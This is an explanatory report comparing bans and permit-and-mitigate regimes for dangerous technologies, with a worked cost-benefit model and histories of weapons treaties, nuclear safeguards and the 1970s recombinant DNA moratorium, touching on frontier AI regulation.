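# Banning or permitting dangerous technologies: how lawmakers have chosen, from weapons treaties to frontier AI

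## What separates a ban from a permit

Lawmakers can respond to a dangerous technology with a ban or a permit-and-mitigate regime. A ban, as used here, is a legal rule that forbids an activity whatever precautions people take. A permit-and-mitigate regime allows the activity if those who carry it out meet conditions, such as holding a licence, building to a safety standard, letting inspectors in or paying for the damage they do. The choice goes back at least to 1868, when a group of mostly European states agreed in St Petersburg not to fire small explosive bullets at each other's soldiers. Since then, governments have banned germ weapons, blinding lasers and, in many countries, the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy. They have allowed gene splicing, nuclear power and most new medicines, under supervision that ranges from light to stifling. Legislators are now considering proposals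 of both kinds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Degrees of prohibition and permission

A ban can cover a technology's use, transfer, production or development. The narrowest bans cover only use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war but left its parties free to make and store both. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids states to use them or transfer them to anyone else, but does not forbid making them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which they later tightened, governments ended nearly all production of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that destroy ozone, but owners of old refrigerators could keep running them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans even the development of germ weapons.

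A weapon that nobody has developed cannot leak or go off by mistake, but a ban on development is apt to catch innocent work, because early research for harmful and for legitimate purposes often looks the same. Technologies that serve both purposes are usually called "dual-use."

Bans also vary in timing. Some are adopted pre-emptively, before a technology is in wide use, and some are moratoriums, which have an end date or stated conditions for lifting them. In 2020, New York State placed a moratorium on facial recognition in schools until at least July 2022 while officials studied it.

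The licence is the central tool for permitting a dangerous technology. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's discretionary permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit, and they place it on a spectrum between outright exemption and outright prohibition. The most lenient kind is the general permit, which an agency issues once for a whole class of activity. Anyone who qualifies may go ahead, in some cases only after notifying the agency. Applicants for a specific permit, the strictest kind, must each submit a file and wait for an answer, as the operator of a nuclear power station does. Biber and Ruhl describe the two defaults as "permitted until prohibited" and "prohibited until permitted". They favour general permits where each instance of the activity can do little harm. Case-by-case review is worthwhile when the risk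 is large and careful conditions can reduce it, and it also gives the agency information about the activity that it would not otherwise have. The paperwork is a heavier burden for small firms than for large ones, and an incumbent who has been through the process once finds it easier the second time.

A standard regulates the result and leaves the method to the operator. The United States is moving from a ban to a standard for civil supersonic flight over land, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited in 1973. In June 2026, according to the trade outlet AIN (2026), the agency proposed letting aircraft exceed Mach 1 if the sonic boom's pressure at ground level stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. It aims to make the change final by mid-2027. The 1973 rule limited speed in order to limit noise, which was reasonable while nobody knew how to fly that fast quietly. The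 FAA now cites flight techniques that keep the boom from reaching the ground.

Liability is the least restrictive option. The maker of a ladder needs no permission to sell it, but must compensate anyone injured because it was faulty. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations for choosing between liability and direct regulation: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The ability to pay matters most for disasters. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause. A company worth $100 million that risks doing $10 billion of damage can lose only one per cent of what its victims would, so liability gives it far too little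 reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, but only up to the sum that insurers will cover.

### Where the line blurs

Few bans are total. The Biological Weapons Convention lets states keep germs of types and in quantities suited to peaceful and protective purposes, and nobody could make vaccines without that exception. The American ban on overland supersonic flight has always allowed exceptions by special authorisation. A licence can also be strict enough to work as a ban, even if nobody voted for one.

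The European Union's treatment of genetically modified crops around the turn of the century is the standard example. The EU had a procedure under which companies applied to sell a crop and regulators assessed whether it was safe, but approvals stopped. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe a political decision by member states to grant no more of them until the EU had agreed a more rigorous system. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and the EU denied that any moratorium existed. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a record kept by the American trade office that brought one of the complaints, a panel found in 2006 that there had been a "general de facto moratorium" between June 1999 and August 2003, and undue delay in handling 24 of the 27 products the complainants had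 named. The panel faulted the moratorium for delay and rejected several broader charges against it, but found that separate national bans by some member states lacked a proper risk assessment.

Whether a statute is labelled a ban or a permit system matters less than whether an applicant who takes every sensible precaution can expect approval. In 2001, European law allowed seed companies to apply to sell new genetically modified crops, but regulators were not approving any, so in practice the companies faced a ban.

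### A worked comparison

A short algebraic model helps show what the choice between a ban and a permit depends on. The model is an illustration, and no legislature has ever decided this way.

Suppose that a technology brings society a benefit B if the law permits it. Safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the chance or size of harm while the activity goes on, cost C. Despite them there remains a chance p of a disaster that does harm H. Permitting is then worth

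B − C − pH.

Under a ban, people fall back on a substitute worth S, and the state spends E on enforcement. Disaster can still happen, with chance q, because somebody evades the rule. Banning is worth

S − E − qH.

The ban comes out ahead when

(p − q)H > (B − C) − (S − E).

The left side is the expected harm that the ban prevents, and the right side is what society gives up to prevent it. Let B = 100, C = 10, S = 40, E = 5, H = 10,000 and p = 0.006. The right side is then 90 − 35 = 55. If evasion is easy, so that q = 0.004, the left side is only 20 and a permit is better than a ban. If inspectors catch nearly all violators and q falls to 0.0001, the left side is 59 and the ban is better. The technology, its benefits and its dangers are the same in both cases, so the ease of detecting violations can by itself change which policy is better.

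With these numbers, a ban is better only if it reduces the chance of disaster, q, below 0.0005, a twelfth of the chance under a permit. Better detection usually costs money too, and the ban's advantage is small enough that the permit is better again if enforcement costs rise from 5 to more than 9. Other changes to the figures matter as much.

| Case | Value of permitting | Value of banning | Better choice |
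|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion easy (q = 0.004) | 30 | −5 | Permit |
| Evasion hard (q = 0.0001) | 30 | 34 | Ban |
| Evasion hard, but a further 10 spent on safeguards halves p to 0.003 | 50 | 34 | Permit |
| Evasion easy, but the substitute is worth 80 | 30 | 35 | Ban |
| Evasion easy, but the disaster is ten times worse (H = 100,000) | −510 | −365 | Ban |

Many arguments over technology are about which row of this table applies. Defenders of a technology tend to say that better safeguards are cheap or that people would evade a ban. Opponents point to available substitutes or to how bad the worst case could be. In the last row, both options are dreadful, but even a ban that often fails is worth having.

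### What the formula leaves out

The most obvious gap is that nobody knows p. An engineer can estimate it for a familiar machine by counting failures, but when a new technology's disaster has never happened, there are no past cases to count. Small errors in p can also change the decision. With q at 0.0001, lowering p from 0.006 to 0.005 reduces the left side to 49, which favors the permit again, but no expert can distinguish between those two values of p for an unprecedented event.

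Ignorance of this kind can be a reason to wait, and economists have worked out when. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave the classic treatment, and one of its two authors restated it in a simple form: Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, takes a tract of wild land that an owner can develop now, later or never. Development is irreversible. The future benefits of developing and of preserving are uncertain now but will be known by the second period. An owner who develops today has settled both periods. An owner who holds off can look at the facts and then pick the better option. In symbols, the gain from being able to look first is

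E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E stands for the expected value. This can never be negative, since choosing after learning the facts is at least as good as choosing before.

The same reasoning applies to a technology that nobody can recall once it is released. Suppose releasing it now brings a gain of 10 this year, and next year it turns out, with equal probability, to bring a gain of 100 or harm of 80. Releasing it now is worth 10 + 50 − 40 = 20 on average, which is better than a permanent ban, worth zero. An ordinary cost-benefit study would compare only those two options. But a one-year moratorium is worth 50 on average, because lawmakers can release the technology if it turns out to be worth 100 and keep it banned if it turns out to be harmful. Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than immediate release, even without any special aversion to risk.

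If nobody learns anything during the year, the moratorium has only lost the first year's gain of 10. Fisher says explicitly that postponement has value only because the decision-maker learns something by it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay can itself do irreversible damage, as when governments put off action on climate change and the planet warms in the meantime. There is little evidence on how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which waiting had real value, but getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's worth right mattered more.

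Some dangers also become apparent only when a technology is used, so a moratorium cannot reveal them. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing and propose a policy between a ban and a permit to handle both. The regulator caps how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, and raises or holds the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result, whatever private information the firm has and however it learns. They also prove that it is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The proof assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap, so it leaves out evasion, the q that decided the worked example.

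Time can also be used to build protection, and its value then depends on how well people use it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator of frontier AI who wants to promise both that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay under a ceiling and that safety rules will delay development by no more than twelve months, so that a rival cannot catch up. In the numerical scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times over the ceiling without protection. A laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months that the deadline allows to close that gap. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule. If it is somewhat more productive than that minimum, doing safety research before development can cut the chance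 of catastrophe to 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. These inputs come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the productivity in question, so the percentages are less informative than the model's structure. Gan also lists what a regulator would have to observe under each rule. A complete pause on research requires checking that no computing power goes into training or improving models, while a risk ceiling requires observing the hazard itself, which is much harder. A ban can therefore be easier to police where safeguards are difficult to measure.

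A single total also hides who gains and who suffers. The benefit B may go mostly to a company and its customers, while H may fall on people who never bought anything from it. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's account, the firm gives too little weight to society's losses or takes an outsized share of the gains. The firm with few assets in Shavell's analysis is in a similar position. Left to itself, such a firm will go ahead in cases where society would not. A government can be biased in the same way if the harm would fall mainly on foreigners or on people not yet born.

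Some prohibitions do not depend on a calculation. The UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptional circumstances to justify torture, so an official could not defend it by showing that B was very large in a particular case. Several technology bans draw on the same kind of conviction, that certain things must not be done to a person whatever the benefit. The formula has no term for a right, and representing one as a very large H misdescribes what people with this conviction believe.

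### The precautionary principle

Environmental law deals with unknown probabilities through the precautionary principle, which comes in many versions. The mildest, Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, provides that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A meeting of scientists, officials and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin produced a stricter version in 1998. Its declaration dropped the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

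*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes four versions of the principle, drawn from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Under the weakest, uncertainty should not rule out regulation. The second requires a margin of safety, and the third requires the best available protective technology. The strictest, the prohibitory version, bans any activity that might do substantial harm unless its backers can show that it presents no appreciable risk. It may be impossible to show that for a new technology, in which case this version has the same effect as the European crop procedure, where applicants can seek a licence but none can get one.

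Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle but calls the strong ones "literally paralyzing", because there are risks on every side and a rule against taking risks forbids inaction as well as action. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad medicines, but some patients die waiting for good ones that would have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were themselves carcinogenic. In the worked comparison, S may likewise carry its own disaster. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. He says they are more alarmed by new hazards than old ones and by losses than forgone gains, and they assume nature is more benign than it is. Governments are inconsistent too. Europe has been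 more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

The objection is strong where the dangers on the two sides are similar in size and kind. It is weaker where one side risks a setback and the other an irreversible loss, because Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then gives a definite reason to hold back, at least while there is something to learn. But a defender who argues this way has given up the simple rule and gone back to comparing outcomes. There can also be irreversible losses on both sides, since patients may die waiting for a drug.

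### Seven questions to put to every case

Writers on technology bans often cite seven features that are supposed to make a ban more likely or more sensible, and these are worth checking in each case.

- Irreversible harm: if the worst happens, is it beyond anyone's power to undo?
- Harm inseparable from use: does the technology do its damage whenever it works as intended, so that no safeguard could remove the harm and leave the use?
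- Low value or good substitutes: would society lose little by going without, either because the technology does little good or because something else does the job?
- Clear definition: can a law describe the forbidden thing precisely enough for courts and inspectors to tell it from its harmless neighbours?
- Detectable violations: does verification exist, meaning a way for others to find out whether people are keeping the rule?
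- Little existing investment: are there few companies, armies or careers that already depend on the technology?
- Moral revulsion: do people recoil from the thing itself, apart from any reckoning of the damage it does?

Most of these features correspond to something in the algebra. If the harm is inseparable from the technology, spending more on C does not lower p. A vague definition raises both E and q, because evaders can redesign their product to fall just outside the wording. Money already invested should not affect a rational choice, but the people who invested it will fight a ban and may know best how to get round it. Moral revulsion does not appear in the algebra, though it may still strongly influence votes. Few comparative studies bear on whether the seven features actually predict which technologies lawmakers ban. A technology's features can also change over time. In 1973, for example,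 nobody could build a supersonic airliner that flew at full speed without a sonic boom.

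## Weapons treaties from 1868 to 1993: explosive bullets, gas, germs and nuclear arms

Governments have been banning particular weapons for longer than they have banned any other modern technology, and several of the early bans failed. Later negotiators knew about these failures and tried to write better rules, so the treaties are a useful first test of the seven features.

### Explosive bullets

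In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, for blowing up ammunition wagons. A version modified in 1867 also exploded on soft targets, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a page in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. Prussia, Austria and others were working on similar ammunition, which ordinary rifles could fire. The inventor of the British version thought that every country would inevitably adopt such ammunition. In 1868 Tsar Alexander II asked other governments to renounce it.

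The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, signed in St Petersburg and archived by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that aim. This test compares a weapon's injuries with its military benefit. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action, so one that explodes inside him adds suffering and gains the army almost nothing. Diplomats used the same test in the 1990s when they banned blinding lasers.

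Russia at first wanted to keep explosive bullets for use against wagons. But nobody could expect soldiers in battle to save one kind of cartridge for wagons and another for men, so the delegates banned the bullets completely. To leave artillery alone, they limited the ban to explosive projectiles under 400 grammes, an arbitrary figure that anyone can apply with a set of scales.

The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and stopped applying if a non-party joined the fighting. Britain, which relied on advanced weapons to make up for its small army, insisted on this reciprocity. European armies therefore remained free to fire explosive bullets at Asian and African opponents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such wounds offended humanity. Britain also refused to discuss Prussia's proposal for a wider rule covering other inventions.

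Belligerents accused each other of breaking the ban in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and in later wars, but the bullets were never widely used. John Ardagh, the head of British military intelligence, thought in 1899 that the ban had survived because armies had never built their tactics around them.

### Balloons and gas shells at The Hague

Ardagh was preparing for a peace conference at The Hague, where delegates in 1899 also agreed to ban expanding bullets, shells that spread poison gas, and dropping explosives from balloons.

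The balloon ban was a five-year moratorium. Powered aeroplanes did not exist yet, and delegates chose a short term so that governments could reconsider once they knew what aircraft could do. The ban expired in September 1905. By then, according to lagen.nu, progress in flying had made many states, especially the great powers, more reluctant to renew it. In 1907 a second conference adopted a new version, to last until a third conference met. The third conference never took place, so the declaration is formally still in force, although air forces have been bombing from aircraft for more than a century. Fisher's argument for waiting depends on governments learning something during the pause, and in this case they learned that aircraft would be valuable in war.

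The delegates argued about how to write a ban on expanding bullets. The Americans wanted a general rule against bullets that cause excessive injury, because an inventor could easily get round a precise description. Other delegations replied that nobody could say what "excessive" meant, and that a vague rule would only produce accusations. The conference chose a precise description, of a bullet with a hard casing that does not entirely cover its core.

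The gas ban was precise too. In the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties promise not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops released gas from cylinders, which are not projectiles. They opened more than 5,700 of them and let the wind carry 170 tonnes of chlorine towards the Allied lines, according to Roos on the History channel's website. Less than four weeks later, a member of the British Parliament asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile, according to Hansard (1915), the parliamentary record. The minister, Harold Tennant, conceded that the wording covered only projectiles, but said the ban was "obviously" about the spread of gas, however it was done.

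Vec's *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law* traces how the legal argument after Ypres also drew on the much older question of poisoned weapons, which the Hague conventions forbade separately. The loophole itself had limited importance, because both sides went on to fire enormous numbers of gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. A better-worded rule would probably have failed too, since each army feared what would happen if only the other side had gas.

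### The Geneva Protocol

After the First World War, a committee of experts at a 1922 conference in Washington concluded that negotiators could not stop countries from making gas. *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, quotes the committee's reasons: nobody could supervise research, and several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. The experts would have allowed gas against soldiers and banned it only against cities.

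Defenders of gas could also cite the St Petersburg test in its favour. Britain officially counted 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed, of whom 6,062 died, or about 3 per cent. Bullets and shrapnel killed a much larger share of the men they hit. Opponents pointed to the suffering of individual victims and to the many civilians harmed by drifting gas. Documents declassified much later showed that the official figures had left out whole categories of victims. The American delegation overruled its own experts and proposed a complete ban on the use of gas, citing public opinion. The Washington treaty never came into force, but the 1925 Geneva Protocol reused its wording and extended the ban to germ warfare.

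Because the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons, and many states reserved the right to reply in kind, it was in practice a promise not to use them first. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) calls it a qualified success at best. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935, Japan used chemical weapons on more than 2,000 occasions in China, and Egypt and Iraq used them later. In the United States, the army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemists it had recruited persuaded the Senate not to ratify the protocol, and the country joined only in 1975. Shiro Ishii, the Japanese army doctor who founded the germ-warfare programme known as Unit 731, read the Japanese delegation's report on the protocol and argued that states would not have bothered to prohibit biological weapons unless they had great potential.

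Germany invented the nerve agents tabun and sarin but did not use them on the battlefield in the Second World War. Grunden and Tuovinen attribute this mainly to fear of retaliation, noting that most of those who did use gas were attacking people who could not respond with it. That pattern fits their explanation well, but the law may also have helped. Fear of retaliation can enforce a promise not to use gas first, and under the protocol each side knew which act would release the other from that promise.

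### Germ weapons: a wide ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive germ weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its parties undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, store or acquire germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it, justifies both the type and the quantity. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces the wording in *Biological Weapons Convention*.

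This wording is an example of the general-purpose criterion, under which a substance is legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it. Technical committees of the League of Nations developed the idea in the years after the Geneva Protocol, and it first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s, according to The Trench. It addresses the problem that the experts of 1922 could not solve. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The rule also covers newly invented chemical and biological agents that are on no list.

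The superpowers could give up germ weapons because they had nuclear ones. Many officials also believed that germs made poor weapons, and British trials at sea had found that sunlight could cut the survival of some airborne agents from minutes to seconds. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, thinks the officials were wrong. The American army had accepted seven agents for use, and a plant in Arkansas could produce 650 tons a month. If he is right, the United States gave up an effective weapon, partly because its nuclear weapons were more effective.

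The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it almost immediately. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose main job was to hide weapons work behind the production of medicines. Davis counts 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, with perhaps another 15,000 people in military laboratories. Grunden and Tuovinen give somewhat lower figures, but by either estimate the Soviet programme was far larger than the one the Americans had closed. Its scientists bred germs that resisted antibiotics, and by 1985 the Soviet armed forces had plague warheads ready for intercontinental missiles.

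In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped through a badly maintained air filter at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated animal feed and refused to let Western observers investigate. Proof of the wider biological weapons programme came only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak after the Soviet Union collapsed.

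An unverified ban can leave honest parties worse off. Once the convention was in place, Western governments closed intelligence desks and let their specialists retire. In 1979, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Soviet leaders did not believe that the Americans had ended their weapons work. Inspection could have helped with both problems, but only if inspectors were able to detect violations.

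Iraq offers some evidence on that. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent inspectors with powers that no ordinary treaty gives. Iraq obstructed them, and they could not get it to admit until July 1995 that it had run an offensive germ programme. Davis reports that the programme had produced about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin, partly with equipment from civilian vaccine plants. So inspectors did uncover a hidden programme, but it took them four years, even in a defeated country under sanctions.

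In the 1990s, states tried to add an inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. UNODA now counts 189 parties to the convention, and they are still discussing verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after an August session the working group had five negotiating days left to finish its proposals for a review conference in 2027.

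### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1972 to 1992, according to lagen.nu, and opened it for signature in January 1993. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

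The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons partly by their intended purpose. According to the text reproduced by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the office that applies the treaty there, they include all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. Police may use tear gas to control riots, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

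Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the convention also sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. These schedules determine where inspectors look and do not limit what is illegal. Chlorine is unlisted because water companies and factories use it widely, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody uses it to poison people.

| Schedule | Examples | Ordinary uses | Main controls |
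|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Very few, such as research and some cancer drugs | A country may hold no more than one tonne in all, for research, medical and protective work |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes, in modest amounts | Plants must declare output above a threshold, one tonne a year for most of the ingredients |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics and other bulk products | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it |

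Each new member then has 30 days to send the OPCW its first declaration, according to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. The member must report and destroy any weapons it owns and any plants that have made them. Governments also report every year on the civilian plants that handle scheduled chemicals.

Inspectors check these declarations on site. At weapons depots they count and seal the munitions, and they watch the destruction. At civilian plants they compare the records with the equipment and stocks, and can take samples to check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Larger plants and more dangerous chemicals get more scrutiny. A member that suspects cheating at an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, which the accused state has no right to refuse. No member asked for one in the convention's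 first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser.

The treaty thus bans chemical weapons but takes a permit-and-mitigate approach to the chemical industry. A plastics company can still make phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, as long as its government reports the quantities and inspectors can visit.

The destruction of old stocks is the convention's greatest success. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States was due to finish by 2007 but needed extensions until 2023. In July of that year the OPCW (2023) announced that inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, a total of 72,304 tonnes. The convention had 193 members by then, and four countries remained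 outside it.

That total covers only what governments chose to declare. Syria joined in 2013, and within a year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stock. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, recounts that President Assad kept using chemical weapons. He had held some back and could easily obtain chlorine. OPCW investigators attributed several attacks to his forces, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect him. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government began searching for what he had hidden. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Koblentz warns that the United States has since stopped paying for such work.

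A system that tracks tonnes also has little chance of finding very small quantities. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a nerve agent from the Novichok family that they had carried in a perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Six months earlier, the OPCW had certified that Russia had destroyed all its declared weapons. Novichok agents were not on any schedule until members added them in 2019, but the attack still breached the treaty because the general-purpose criterion covers any poison meant to kill.

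### Nuclear technology: one science under two rules

A nuclear reactor and a nuclear bomb both release energy by splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium. A state that masters the first has learned much of what it needs for the second, and a ban on the whole science would have cost the world a source of electricity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 separates the two. Five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties gave up the right to acquire them. In return the treaty confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, on condition that those without weapons accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). (In this treaty "safeguards" means inspection and accounting, a narrower sense than the word usually has.)

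The system works as well as it does because every bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction but is very hard to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of the useful isotope, uranium-235. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and bomb designers usually want about 90. To enrich uranium that far, a state must run thousands of centrifuges or some other large plant. The alternative, plutonium, forms inside reactor fuel, but workers must dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. Both materials give off radiation that instruments can identify.

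Inspectors therefore keep accounts of material, much as an auditor does with money. They count fuel rods, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories, and they leave cameras and seals behind so that nobody can move anything unnoticed between visits. The central sum is

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

A store that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 100 should hold 520. If inspectors find 511, then 9 kilograms are missing. That loss is serious because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. The agency also aims to detect a diversion before the material could become a weapon, which for separated plutonium means within about a month.

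The method is less reliable where material flows through pipes and tanks. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its operators can measure it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, and the accounts alone could not rule out a theft of that size. Such a plant therefore also needs cameras, seals and the constant presence of inspectors.

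The accounts also cover only what a state declares. Before 1991, Iraq passed its inspections while secretly working to enrich uranium elsewhere. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched material. In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found from samples that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but other states could not agree on a response that changed the government's mind. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

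India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed lower, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American or Soviet nuclear weapons for protection.

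### Usefulness, definition and verification

Armies gave up explosive bullets, which they hardly needed, and refused to give up aircraft. But usefulness alone does not explain which weapons states renounce. More than 180 states have renounced nuclear weapons, the most powerful there are, because they got reactors, and often an ally's protection, in exchange, and because powerful countries put pressure on those that hesitated. Explaining bans by usefulness can also become circular, because a weapon that armies have abandoned tends to look useless afterwards.

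The American delegates of 1899 were right that precise wording encourages evasion. The gas declaration defined the weapon by how the gas was delivered, which an army could change in a few months. The 400-gramme limit lasted because nobody had much reason to get round it. Defining a weapon by its purpose closes such gaps, but somebody then has to prove the purpose, which is hard when the same fermenter can brew either vaccine or anthrax. Fissile material is unusual because it can be defined by its physical properties.

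The verification a ban needs depends on what it prohibits. A ban on use needs few inspectors, since doctors and survivors can describe an attack, although by then the harm has happened. A ban on possession can prevent the attack, but only if inspectors can enter places that governments prefer to keep closed and find evidence there. An arsenal of nerve gas weighs tonnes and a nuclear bomb takes kilograms of plutonium, but germs can be grown from a small sample, so a country doesn't need to keep a stockpile. The Soviet plan for germ warfare relied on seed cultures, from which factories could produce huge quantities once war was near. An inspector who visited one of those factories in peacetime might have seen idle equipment and no weapons.

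## Gene splicing, ozone-depleting gases and asbestos from 1974 to today

While Soviet officials set up a secret germ-weapons programme in 1973 and 1974, American biologists worried that they might make a dangerous germ by accident. They had just learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. A bacterium that takes up the joined DNA copies it every time it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out.

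### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in the journal *Science* that July. They asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments they thought most dangerous until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other gene splicing could continue. The group admitted that its concern was about possible dangers and that it had hardly any data on real ones.

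No law backed the request, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. Compliance was easy because few laboratories had mastered the technique and most of the people in them knew each other. The pause also covered a small part of the field, lasted less than a year, and came before any company had a product to lose.

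About 150 scientists and several lawyers met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The lawyers explained how a court might treat a laboratory that made somebody ill. The pause had produced little new evidence about the hazards, and its main benefit was time to design safeguards. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* reports the participants' agreement that most of the work should resume, with containment planned into each experiment and matched to its estimated risk. Containment would start high and be reduced only when evidence justified it. The participants also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the facilities of the time.

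### Matching containment to risk

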